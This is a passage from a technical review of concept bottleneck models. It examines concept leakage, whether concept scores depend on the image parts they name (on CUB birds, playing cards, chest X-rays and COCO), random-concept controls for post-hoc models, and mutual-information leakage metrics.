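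Researchers often draw conclusions from differences of this size. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares two models with 16 concepts that reach 65.8% and 63.2% on CUB. It also reports 73.8% for a sequentially trained model with all 112 concepts and calls this a "zero-leakage protocol" because the label loss can't affect the concept scores. Sequential training doesn't rule out leakage, though, because concept scores can carry extra species information even without the label loss, as the ResNet50 model's did.

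Saralajew and colleagues recommend that researchers keep reporting species accuracy, but also report the probe accuracy, the bypass gap, the information in any internal vectors, and the accuracy achievable from the true annotations. Where a dataset marks the parts of each object, they also recommend checking whether concept scores depend on the right part. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that accuracy alone can't guarantee interpretability, and want researchers to test whether a model's accuracy changes when irrelevant concepts replace relevant ones.

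The additional accuracy isn't necessarily a defect. Saralajew and colleagues share Espinosa Zarlenga's view of incomplete concept sets, but they consider CUB's 112 concepts incomplete, while he calls them complete. Both are right, because they refer to different labels. The species-level lists determine the species by construction, but the concepts an annotator recorded for a single photograph often don't. The audit covers only CUB, so how much of this applies to other datasets is unknown. The knee X-rays, for instance, have separate concept values for each image, so a model can't obtain them by looking up the severity grade.

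## Do concept scores respond to the feature they name?

A concept score can be right in almost every photograph without depending on the feature it names. Suppose every photograph of a species has the same label for "grey legs", as in the usual version of CUB, and that the legs are visible in 60% of the photographs and the head in 95%. A score based on the legs lacks evidence in 40% of the photographs, compared with 5% for a score based on recognising the species by its head. Using the head therefore gives a lower concept loss, so training favours it even without the label loss.

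Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a formula for how accurate such a substitute can be. Suppose a model already predicts s other concepts perfectly. Each occurs in at least a share β of the images and, when it occurs, predicts the concept in question with an error of at most α. A predictor that uses only those other concepts can then have an error no higher than α + (1 − β)^s, where the second term is the chance that none of them occurs. With α = 5%, β = 30% and s = 10, the limit is 7.8%. (The second term is only right if the other concepts occur independently of each other, which bird attributes often don't.)

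The same team uses "locality" to mean that a score depends only on the part of the input that determines the concept. Locality is the easiest aspect of grounding to test, because CUB labels the location of each body part.

### Maps of the pixels behind a score

A saliency map estimates how much each pixel contributed to an output. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, those for "bill shape" missed the bill, and those for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. Both joint and independent models had this problem. The evidence consists of example photographs, so it's unclear how often this happens.

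Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, trained CUB models with concept accuracies of 95% to 97% and found relevance spread over the whole bird with every training method they used. For the independent model, the most relevant pixel was on average about 100 pixels from the annotated body part, in images 299 pixels wide. Two random points in such an image are about 156 pixels apart on average, and two random points on the bird would be closer.

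That figure comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes an output back through the network and divides it among the inputs. With integrated gradients on the same model, the distance was about a third greater for most body parts, so some of the measured error must come from the mapping method.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) made the largest comparison of this kind in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. For each concept present in a photograph, they drew a box 90 pixels wide around the peak of the concept's map and checked whether the annotated part was inside. Ordinary CBMs passed 11.7% to 26.2% of the time, depending on which of eight networks they were built on. If the images were 224 pixels wide, the usual size for such networks, the box covers 16% of the picture, so these scores are not far from what random placement would give. The network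 with the highest species accuracy, 81.5%, had the lowest score. Rounding the concepts to yes or no made little difference, with scores from 10.4% to 28.1%.

Huang and colleagues also built a CBM that compares local image features with learned examples of parts. It passed 42% to 70% of the time with similar species accuracy. The comparison somewhat favors this model because its maps came from its part detectors, while the other models' maps came from a separate saliency method. But blacking out the relevant part significantly reduced its concept accuracy, which is better evidence that its scores depended on those parts.

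### Playing cards and chest X-rays

All the results so far come from CUB, where concepts occur in fixed combinations and the concept labels are often wrong for a particular photograph. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024) separates these two problems using pictures of three playing cards. The concepts are the cards, and the task label is the type of poker hand. In one version, the three cards are drawn at random from the full pack. In another, each of six types of hand always consists of the same three cards, much as each CUB species has a single list of attributes. Every card named in the concept labels is visible in both versions, so only the combinations differ.

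With random cards, most scores had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card, compared with 33% for an even spread. With fixed hands, most scores failed the test, although concept accuracy was slightly higher (99.99% against 99.93%). These concept predictors learned without the label loss, so fixed hands were enough to cause the failure.

The exceptions fit this explanation. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could not learn from the data which was which. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, with different cards in each, and its score did depend on the right card. The score for the five of clubs also seemed to depend on the right card, but so did the scores for the other two cards in its hand, which depended on the five of clubs as well. A map can evidently peak on the right card only because the maps for the other cards in the hand peak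 there too.

With the random cards, LRP located the right card when the data allowed the model to learn it. Errors in the saliency method are therefore unlikely to be the whole reason for the poor bird maps, although a printed card is easier to locate than a wing.

The team had mixed results on real images from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, each labeled for findings such as fractures and fluid in the lungs. Even for the finding with the best result, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined. When the team kept only the most common combinations of findings, the maps for different findings became nearly identical. This made the maps worse for some findings and better for others, such as "lung opacity", for the same reason as with the five of clubs. A program had extracted the training labels from written reports, and the team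 counted uncertain findings as present, so per-image labels may not help much if they are inaccurate.

### Where concept scores peak on a bird

The CUB audit by Saralajew and colleagues includes a test that needs no saliency method, because each score in their 33-pixel model comes from a single patch. They counted a hit if the centre of that patch was within about 34 pixels of the annotated part, in images 224 pixels wide. They tested only cases in which the part was visible, the annotator was fairly sure of the concept and the model predicted it correctly.

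| Body part | Hits, species-level labels | Hits, per-image labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

Under species-level labels, the scores for most concepts peaked near the head, which identifies the species well. The 80% for head concepts is therefore not evidence of good grounding, and its drop to 59% under per-image labels matters little. The two models differed only in their concept labels, and neither was trained on the label loss, so this is strong evidence that species-level labels cause the bias towards the head.

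Per-image labels only partly fix the problem. Over all parts, hits rose from 42% to 48%. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description but different parts, such as a black wing and a black tail. Each concept's peak was closer to its own part than to the other 52% of the time with species-level labels and 57% with per-image labels, where chance is 50%. Legs and tails may have remained so difficult because they are small and at the edge of the bird.

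### Hiding the named part

Another test is to cover a body part and see whether the score changes. Raman and colleagues did this for CUB and for COCO, a set of everyday scenes whose concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. The table shows the average change in a concept score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model and dataset | Named part or object covered | Unrelated one covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
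| CBM, CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CEM, CUB | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CBM, COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| CEM, COCO | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CUB, covering one part of the bird rather than another made little difference to the concept scores. The small size of the changes is less informative than the comparison between the two columns, because the averages include absent concepts. If a bird's wing isn't red, a well-grounded "red wing" score is near zero whether or not the wing is covered. On COCO, the comparison shows some sensitivity to the right object, at least for the ordinary CBM.

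In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested only concepts present in the image, to avoid the problem of absent concepts. They studied models that learn concepts from other AI systems' judgements instead of human annotations. On CUB, two existing models kept 87% and 90% of their original concept scores when the relevant region was blanked out. The researchers' own model, which they had trained to use the right region, kept 79%, so even it depended heavily on the rest of the image.

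Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the image that a concept names and recorded the concept score and the predicted species. The CEM's score for that concept fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area and 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

The likely explanation is the CEM's side channel. But the blur may also have changed the scores of other concepts, and some species predictions may have changed because of the blur itself. A score close to 1 can also hide a loss of evidence. If its logit falls from 6 to 3, the score falls only from 0.998 to 0.953.

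The 33-pixel model responded much more to blurring. Its scores, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than they did under a random blur. Most of the response again came from the head. Blurring the head lowered head-concept scores by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135.

Masked and blurred photographs are unlike the training data, so a model's response to them may not reflect its normal behaviour. Raman and colleagues partly addressed this by filling the covered area with average pixel values instead of black, which gave similar results. Unfamiliar input is also more likely to explain a large change than a small one, so it is a weak explanation for scores that barely change when the named part is hidden.

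The objection is stronger against another of their tests. They trained models on pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position was unrelated to the shapes at the others. All the models had perfect concept accuracy. The team then searched for the change to the rest of the picture that would most alter the score for one shape. These changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models. So a score can depend on irrelevant pixels even when the shapes are uncorrelated. But only a deliberate search would produce such pictures, so the result is weak evidence about how the models score ordinary ones.

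### Birds with one changed attribute

A better test would change only the named feature of an otherwise normal bird. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make 38,400 such pictures, including blue jays with yellow crowns. An automatic check filtered the pictures, and people then inspected a sample. A well-grounded model should predict the new attribute and stop predicting the old one. The last column below averages the results on these two criteria.

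| Model and training labels | Reports the new attribute | Doesn't report the old one | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent CBM, species-level | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46% |
| Joint CBM, species-level | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44% |
| Independent CBM, per-image | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53% |
| Joint CBM, per-image | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47% |
| CEM, species-level | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95% |

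Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That comparison penalizes models that rarely report any attribute, since one that always answered "no" would get 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The average of the two columns corrects for this, because any model that always gives the same answer averages 50%, while one that reports the species' usual attributes whatever the image shows averages 0%. The independent CBM with species-level labels averaged 46%, although its accuracy for the same attributes on real CUB photographs was 95.9%.

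Among the four CBMs, adding the label loss lowered the average by 2 points with species-level labels and by 6 with per-image labels. Switching from species-level to per-image labels raised it by 7 points for independent models and by 3 for joint ones. The model with neither the label loss nor species-level labels did best but was still 42 points below people. Some attributes usually occur together in real birds, which may account for part of the remaining gap, as co-occurrence did for the fixed hands of cards. The models may also have reacted to flaws in the generated pictures that people didn't notice.

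The CEM's lead is surprising, given how little its scores responded to blurring in the audit. Bader and colleagues' CEM was only 77.9% accurate on these attributes in real photographs, so it may have learned the species lists less thoroughly than the CBMs did.

### When context is legitimate evidence

Raman and colleagues found that even large masks over a bird's tail barely changed confident predictions about its colour and shape. They suggest that models learn to infer tail colour from the chest because some training photographs hide the tail. Species-level labels reward this kind of inference, which is like a birdwatcher seeing only a crow's head and safely concluding that its legs are black. Raman and colleagues still count it as a failure, because a score that relies on such correlations no longer indicates what the model detected in the image.

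Whether inferring a part from context is a failure depends on what the user takes the score to mean. If the part is hidden, inference may give the best available answer, though the user should be able to tell that the score was inferred. Inference is much harder to defend when the part is visible, as it was in the audit's localisation test, and it can't be defended when the part contradicts the context. The independent CBM with species-level labels still predicted the old attribute in 48% of the pictures that no longer showed it.

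Inferred scores can also make the evidence for a label look stronger than it is. A radiologist who sees high scores for bone spurs and joint-space narrowing will probably count them as two findings. But if the model inferred the bone-spur score from the narrowing, that score adds no evidence beyond the narrowing itself.

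## Why can meaningless concepts produce accurate predictions?

Most of the models described so far learned their concepts from human annotations, which few real tasks have. A post-hoc CBM avoids the need for them by starting from a trained network. The developer freezes this network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called activations. An added concept layer converts the activations into concept scores, and a label predictor, usually linear, predicts the label from those scores.

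The labels for training the concept layer come either from a different dataset that people have already annotated, such as Broden, a collection of images with labelled textures, objects and parts, or from a vision-language model. In a label-free CBM, a design from 2023, the target for "black wings" is the similarity between CLIP's representation of the photograph and its representation of those words. Srivastava and colleagues instead use Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text queries, to search each photograph for the concepts. A language model often writes the list of concepts too, given only the class names.

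A concept bottleneck model can be nearly as accurate as the network it is built on, even if its concept layer consists of random numbers.

### How a random layer keeps the information

Suppose the frozen network reduces a photograph to two activations, (3, 1), and the concept layer multiplies them by a matrix of arbitrary weights:

[[1, 2], [2, −1]] × (3, 1) = (1×3 + 2×1, 2×3 − 1×1) = (5, 5)

The developer names the two scores "black wings" and "wedge-shaped tail", although the weights used to compute them have nothing to do with wings or tails. This loses no information, because multiplying (5, 5) by the inverse matrix, [[0.2, 0.4], [0.4, −0.2]], gives (3, 1) again. If the original network recognised a crow by a first activation above 2, the label predictor can check whether 0.2 × "black wings" + 0.4 × "wedge-shaped tail" is above 2, and it will be right exactly as often. A user who reads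 the weights 0.2 and 0.4 will conclude that the tail counts twice as much as the wings.

Tapli and colleagues call the general version the linearity problem. If the concept layer multiplies the activations by W_c and the label predictor multiplies the result by W_f, the two steps are equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, W_f W_c. With enough concepts, this matrix can match any linear classifier applied directly to the activations, so they conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. They are right about what the model can compute, but the two steps would combine in the same way if every concept were meaningful, so the redundancy doesn't show that the scores lack meaning.

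With fewer concepts than activations, a random layer loses some information. Srivastava and colleagues proved a limit on how much this matters. Take any linear function of the d activations, with weights w, and approximate it as well as possible from k random concepts. The average squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and zero for k ≥ d,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. A ResNet-18 network has 512 activations, so 256 random concepts halve this bound and 512 remove the error completely.

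Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that far fewer may be enough, because activations don't fill the space available to them. Suppose a network has three activations but the third is always the sum of the other two, as in (3, 1, 4). Two scores, say the first activation plus the third (7) and the second minus the third (−3), then determine all three. Their general argument makes three assumptions:

- The activations lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, where m can be much smaller than d.
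- The original network's classifier is linear up to its final softmax.
- The concept layer has at least m concepts with random, normally distributed weights. A reversible function such as tanh may follow.

Under these assumptions, any activations a can be written as Uz, where U describes the subspace and z holds m coordinates. The concept scores are c = σ(PUz), where P contains the random weights and σ is the reversible function. A label predictor can undo σ, solve for z, and rebuild the activations as a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c), where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse. If it then applies the original classifier, its predictions match the original network's on every image.

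Real activations probably lie near a curved surface instead of a flat one. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that a random projection to enough dimensions approximately preserves the distances between a finite set of points, and a later version extends this to smooth curved surfaces. The number of random concepts needed grows in proportion to the surface's own dimension m, but only with the logarithm of the activation dimension d. If the distances are approximately preserved, different activations get different scores, and a sufficiently flexible label predictor can tell them apart. The lemma doesn't guarantee that training will find such a predictor, or that a linear one would be enough, so the argument needs experiments to support it.

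### Random vectors and Roman law

Schmalwasser and colleagues built concept layers from random vectors, froze those layers and trained only a sparse linear label predictor on CUB, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the same network without a concept layer, and the network's activations became easier to reconstruct from the concept scores. Post-hoc and label-free models with real concepts were only marginally more accurate than random layers of the same size. Mahinpei and colleagues had earlier found that accuracy also rose as they added random planes through pixel space, without a pretrained network.

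Tapli and colleagues used meaningless concept names instead of random weights on ImageNet100, a dataset with 100 classes of photographs. One concept list consisted of random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and another of words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law, such as "mancipatio". Linear CBMs with either list were over 85% accurate. The reason differs slightly from the random-vector case because a vision-language model supplies the training targets. Its similarity score between an image and "hboxpfschan" still varies with what the image shows, so the score can be informative even though the name means nothing.

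Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear step inside the concept layer to stop the two linear steps from merging, and found that the choice of concepts then did affect accuracy. The linear model's accuracy was 87.96% and the non-linear model's was 82.27%. Non-linearity alone doesn't guarantee that the choice of concepts will affect accuracy, though, because the reconstruction described above still works when the concept layer ends in a tanh.

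### Limiting the concepts behind each class

A random score mixes all the activations together, so recovering any one of them usually takes many scores. In the example with two activations, (3, 1) and (1, 2) both give a "black wings" score of 5. A label predictor can't distinguish them using that score alone, but it can if it also uses the second score, which is 5 for the first pair and 0 for the second. A meaningful concept, however, may be useful alone, so Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label predictor.

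They set this number to 5, few enough for a person to inspect, and included random concept layers as a control. VLG-CBM is their own model. ImageNet here means the full set of 1,000 classes.

| Dataset and frozen network | Random concepts | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
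| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Random concepts now score far lower in most rows, and the gap narrows as the limit is loosened. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, VLG-CBM leads them by 32 percentage points at an NEC of 5, but by only 12 when accuracy is averaged over six limits from 5 to 30. Accuracy under a tight limit is therefore better evidence about the concepts than accuracy without one.

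The last row is the exception, with random concepts beating the label-free CBM by 15 points and coming within 7 of VLG-CBM. A likely reason is that this ResNet-18 had already been trained to recognise the CUB species, as Debole, Barbiero and colleagues mention in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2026). If the activations already separate the species well, a few random mixtures of them may be enough. The limit is also looser than it sounds because it applies to each class, so 200 species can have 1,000 weights between them, and training can pick the most useful of the 512 random scores for each species.

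A low NEC also can't prevent leakage into a single score, as happened in Margeloiu and colleagues' knee models with one concept.

VLG-CBM's lead over random concepts may come partly from how its concept labels are made. When Srivastava and colleagues label a photograph, they use the detector to check only for concepts that the language model listed for that photograph's class. If "black wings" is on the list for crows but not for ravens, every raven gets the label "no" for that concept, even if its wings are black. The concept labels therefore contain information about the class, much as CUB's species-level labels do.

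The same team tested whether the five most important concepts are enough to explain a prediction. When they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class on CUB, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% and 98% for two other designs, LaBo and LM4CV. A display of the top five concepts would therefore leave out much of what determines these models' answers. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but the team had trained it to use about five concepts per class, so there was little left to delete.

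### How trained concepts come out wrong

In practice, the worry is that a trained concept layer can be wrong and the label predictor will compensate for its errors. Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse two ways that training produces wrong concepts.

One is a shift between datasets. A concept layer that learns "striped" from abstract patterns may not recognise a striped object, even though the word means the same in both settings. A theorem from work on domain adaptation bounds the resulting error:

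error on the task ≤ error on the concept dataset + ½ × divergence + two further terms

The other terms account for the limited sample size and the possibility that no single rule suits both datasets. To estimate the divergence, the team trains a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. If its error rate is e, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. A divergence of 2 adds 1 to the error bound. Since the error for a concept between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1, the bound then guarantees nothing. The divergence is still useful for comparing datasets. Its correlation with the actual loss of concept accuracy was above 0.9 on artificial images and above 0.85 between CUB and Broden, and estimating it requires no concept labels for the task.

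The other cause is systematic labelling error. Let δ(x) be the label a vision-language model gives minus the true label, and f(x) the activations. For the usual linear concept layers, the team shows that training on the wrong labels still gives the best layer for the true concepts if

E[δ(x) ⊗ f(x)] = 0,

meaning that the errors are unrelated to the activations on average. A detector that reports "boat" whenever it sees water violates this, and the concept layer learns to detect water. Random mistakes do much less damage. If a quarter of all labels are flipped at random, the average label falls from 1 to 0.75 where the concept is present and rises from 0 to 0.25 where it is absent. Strictly, such flips don't satisfy the condition, because the direction of each error depends on the true value, but both averages stay on the correct side of 0.5.

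The team tested both causes on Elements, a set of artificial pictures in which each object has a shape, a colour and a texture. The task was to assign a picture of a single object to one of 36 classes. Since the true concepts are known, the team could replace the learned label predictor with the correct rule for mapping concepts to classes. If the concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, this rule should predict the classes accurately.

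| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Learned label predictor | Correct rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task pictures, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of several objects that all share the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Pictures in which at least one object has the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Visually different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task pictures, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
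| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

A developer who looked only at the learned label predictor would see eight equally good models. With the correct rule, the VLG-CBM barely beats the 2.8% accuracy of guessing. Its scores still contain enough information to identify every class, but only a label predictor that has learned what the scores encode can use it.

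Concept accuracy can be misleading here too. Grounding DINO rarely detected the concepts, so a model that usually predicts "no" can still have high concept accuracy, as on CUB. The model in the second row has a concept accuracy of only 70% but works almost perfectly with the correct rule, probably because its scores rank the concepts correctly but fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

The team suggests ranking sources of labels by how strongly their errors correlate with the activations, but the differences here are too small to be a basis for choosing a labeller. Grounding DINO ranks best, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet its model did by far the worst with the correct rule. The Elements images, geometric shapes on a white background, are unlike the photographs these systems learned from, so the results show how completely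 a label predictor can hide bad concepts but not how often this happens with ordinary images. On CUB, where the team checked 50 concepts, all three systems' errors were again significantly correlated with the activations.

### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Debole and colleagues measured concept quality on tasks where human or computer-generated labels were available. Besides CUB, they used CelebA, with "gender" as the label and 39 other attributes as concepts, and Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, where the label is whether the scene contains a red pill. Every model had to use the dataset's own list of concepts, which ruled out the odd ones that language models sometimes suggest, such as "a loud caw" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" for CUB.

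Label quality varied widely between datasets. On CUB, 97% of the concepts that Grounding DINO detected were correct, and it found 90% of those present. On Shapes3D, only 18% of its detections were correct, and it found 64% of the concepts present. The CUB result may overstate the detector's accuracy. If the team followed Srivastava and colleagues in searching each image only for concepts listed for its class, the species lists would have ruled out most false detections in advance.

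The table shows averages over five runs. LEAK is the team's own leakage score, where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Dataset | Concept labels | Label F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D | True labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3D | CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Shapes3D | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | Human | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
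| CelebA | CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Human | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CUB | CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On all three datasets, the label-free CBM predicted labels about as well as the model with true or human concept labels, but its concept predictions were far worse. A concept AUC of 0.25 is puzzling because guessing gives an ordinary AUC of 0.5, so 0.25 would mean that the model tends to give higher scores to examples without the concept. The figure may instead be the area under a precision–recall curve, where guessing scores about the concept's frequency. The gap between the models is large under either measure.

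To compute LEAK, the team sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each number ℓ, they train one linear classifier on the model's scores for the first ℓ concepts and another on the true values, then subtract the second classifier's F1 from the first's. They count negative gaps as zero, average the gaps over all ℓ, and divide by the largest possible average. Suppose there are two concepts, the true values give F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.9, and the model's scores give 0.8 and 0.85. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so their average is 0.15. F1 cannot exceed 1 and the true values average 0.7, so the largest possible average gap is 0.3 and LEAK is 0.5.

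Unlike the information-theoretic leakage scores, LEAK depends on how well the model's concepts predict the label compared with the true ones, so low values are hard to interpret. VLG-CBM's 0.06 on Shapes3D mostly reflects concept scores too poor to predict the label at all, a limitation that Debole and colleagues acknowledge. On CUB, the true values of all 112 concepts are enough to identify the species, so the model's scores can hardly predict it better. The label-free CBM gets a LEAK of 0.01 there even though it identifies species well from very inaccurate concept scores. High values are also hard to interpret because they can include legitimate detail in continuous scores.

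When the team checked LEAK on simulated concepts, LEAK was 0.02 for concepts drawn at random without reference to the input, because they contain no information. It was about 0.58 for the true concepts multiplied by a random matrix. A random concept layer is like the second case, because its weights are arbitrary but it computes its concept scores from the image.

Longer concept lists may make the problem worse. For CUB, the original label-free CBM used 370 concepts, VLG-CBM used 723 and LaBo used at least 2,000. Debole and colleagues gave each model 112 concepts, and all three were less accurate than in the original work. They suggest that a longer list lets more information about the label pass through the concept layer. This fits the theorem about random layers, which depends on the number of concepts regardless of their meaning.

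### What a random-concept control can show

If accuracy hardly changes when a developer replaces the concepts with random ones, then accuracy is no evidence that the original concepts were meaningful, though they may have been. Suppose a network's two activations measure exactly how black the wings are and how wedge-shaped the tail is. A concept layer that passes them on unchanged outputs (3, 1), and the random layer from earlier outputs (5, 5). Label predictors built on the two layers can be equally accurate, even though the first layer's scores measure exactly what their names describe. The models on CUB come close to a real example, because VLG-CBM had much better concepts than the label-free CBM but a lower label F1.

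Beating a random control is only modest evidence in a model's favour, since the advantage can come from class information in the concept labels. The comparison can also be unfair. At an NEC of 5, Srivastava and colleagues found that LM4CV was 3.8% accurate on ImageNet, against 18.0% for random concepts. But LM4CV connects every class to every concept, so the limit left it with five concepts for all 1,000 classes, while the random layer had 4,096 available.

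Applying the correct rule, as in the Elements test, or comparing the scores with true concept values gives much more direct evidence. Both require reliable concept labels for at least some of the task's images, but people usually build post-hoc or label-free models because they have too few such labels.

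## How can unfaithful concept use be measured?

Concept accuracy does not detect leakage that leaves every concept score on the correct side of 0.5. Measures of leakage therefore compare the information in a concept's score with the information in its true value, usually using mutual information.

### Counting the extra bits

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers. If half the animals in a dataset are cats and half are dogs, the uncertainty (or entropy) of the label is H(y) = 1 bit. Knowing some quantity a leaves an uncertainty of H(y | a), and the mutual information is the difference:

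I(a; y) = H(y) − H(y | a)

Every cat and every dog has fur, so the true value of "fur" carries 0 bits about the label. But if the "fur" score is 0.96 for every cat and 0.94 for every dog, as in the earlier example, the score fully determines the label and carries 1 bit. The amount of information depends on how much the two groups of scores overlap, not on the size of the gap itself. If the scores were normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.01, they would carry about 0.49 bits.

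Parisini and colleagues define leakage as an excess of this kind and distinguish two forms. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is extra information about the label, and interconcept leakage (ICL) is extra information that the concepts carry about each other. Moreau and colleagues, who adopted both scores, write them as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

ICL_ij = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) − I(c_i; c_j)] / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)))

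where c_i is the true value of concept i and ĉ_i is its score. Both run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall figures are averages over its concepts and over pairs of concepts. The "fur" score has the maximum CTL, (1 − 0)/1 = 1. Papers normalise ICL in different ways, so values from different studies aren't directly comparable. With continuous scores, H(ĉ) also depends on how finely one divides the scores into bins.

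*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies the scores to models for diagnosing a severe lung condition. It explains that a negative difference indicates poor concept learning, since the learned concept then predicts the label less well than the true one. The paper ranks a model as leaking more than another if one of its two scores is higher and the other is comparable. If one score is higher and the other lower, the rule can't rank them. CTL hardly differed between the paper's models, so the ranking depended on ICL.

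These scores detect a problem in only one of the four crow, raven and gull models from the start. The label has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and the true value of either concept carries 0.92 bits of information about it. One model's "black wings" score is 0.9 for crows, 0.7 for ravens and 0.1 for gulls, so it carries all 1.58 bits and its CTL is 0.42. The other three models get zero on both scores. The model with a side channel displays correct concepts, and so does the model that detects water, as long as every gull is at sea. In the model whose two concept names were swapped, each unit carries exactly as much information as the concept it is named after, because the two concepts happen to be equally informative.

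### Checking the scores against interventions

Parisini and colleagues tested how well CTL and ICL predict the effect of a person correcting every concept. Their intervention score is the accuracy of a label predictor trained from scratch on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when given true concepts.

Both measures can be calculated for the hall-lamp model that bent its two scores to suit a linear label predictor. A linear predictor trained on the true switch positions is right for three of the four combinations, or 75%. The model's own predictor treats the lamp as lit if the two scores sum to more than 1.25. With true values the sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it is right only when both switches are down, or 25% of the time. The intervention score is therefore 75% − 25% = 50 percentage points. CTL also indicates unfaithful use. It is 1 because the true position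 of one switch carries no information about the lamp, but either bent score determines whether it is lit.

Across the team's models, the leakage scores strongly predicted the intervention score, and did so more reliably than earlier measures. Of the two leakage scores, CTL was usually the more important. Concept accuracy was not sensitive enough to replace them. In a small task with two yes-or-no concepts, a hard CBM and a joint CBM with λ = 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy, although the joint model's scores for one concept formed extra clusters that depended on the label and the other concept. At λ = 0.01, those scores were distributed more like the label than the concept.

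The team considers interventions an insensitive test of leakage, which limits this validation. In its view, poor performance after correction always means that leakage has occurred, but good performance doesn't rule it out. A measure that predicts the intervention score well may therefore miss the same leakage that interventions miss. The claim about poor performance is also too strong. In the crow model with exchanged names, the true values for a crow give the label predictor a combination it has never received, so correction can produce the wrong species even though neither concept score carries extra information.

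The team used the CTL and ICL scores to study the causes of leakage described earlier, such as missing concepts and a weak concept loss. Using the same scores, it found heavy leakage in CEMs under every setting it tried.

### Purity measures and conditional information

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two measures of impurity in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). Both cover information about other concepts but not about the label.

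The oracle impurity score (OIS) resembles the test that Mahinpei and colleagues used on their impure units. For each pair of concepts, a small network learns to predict the true value of concept j from the score of concept i. The AUCs of these networks fill a k × k table, π(ĉ, c), and a second table, π(c, c), holds the AUCs achievable from the true values:

OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. With CUB's 112 concepts, one such table requires 12,432 networks.

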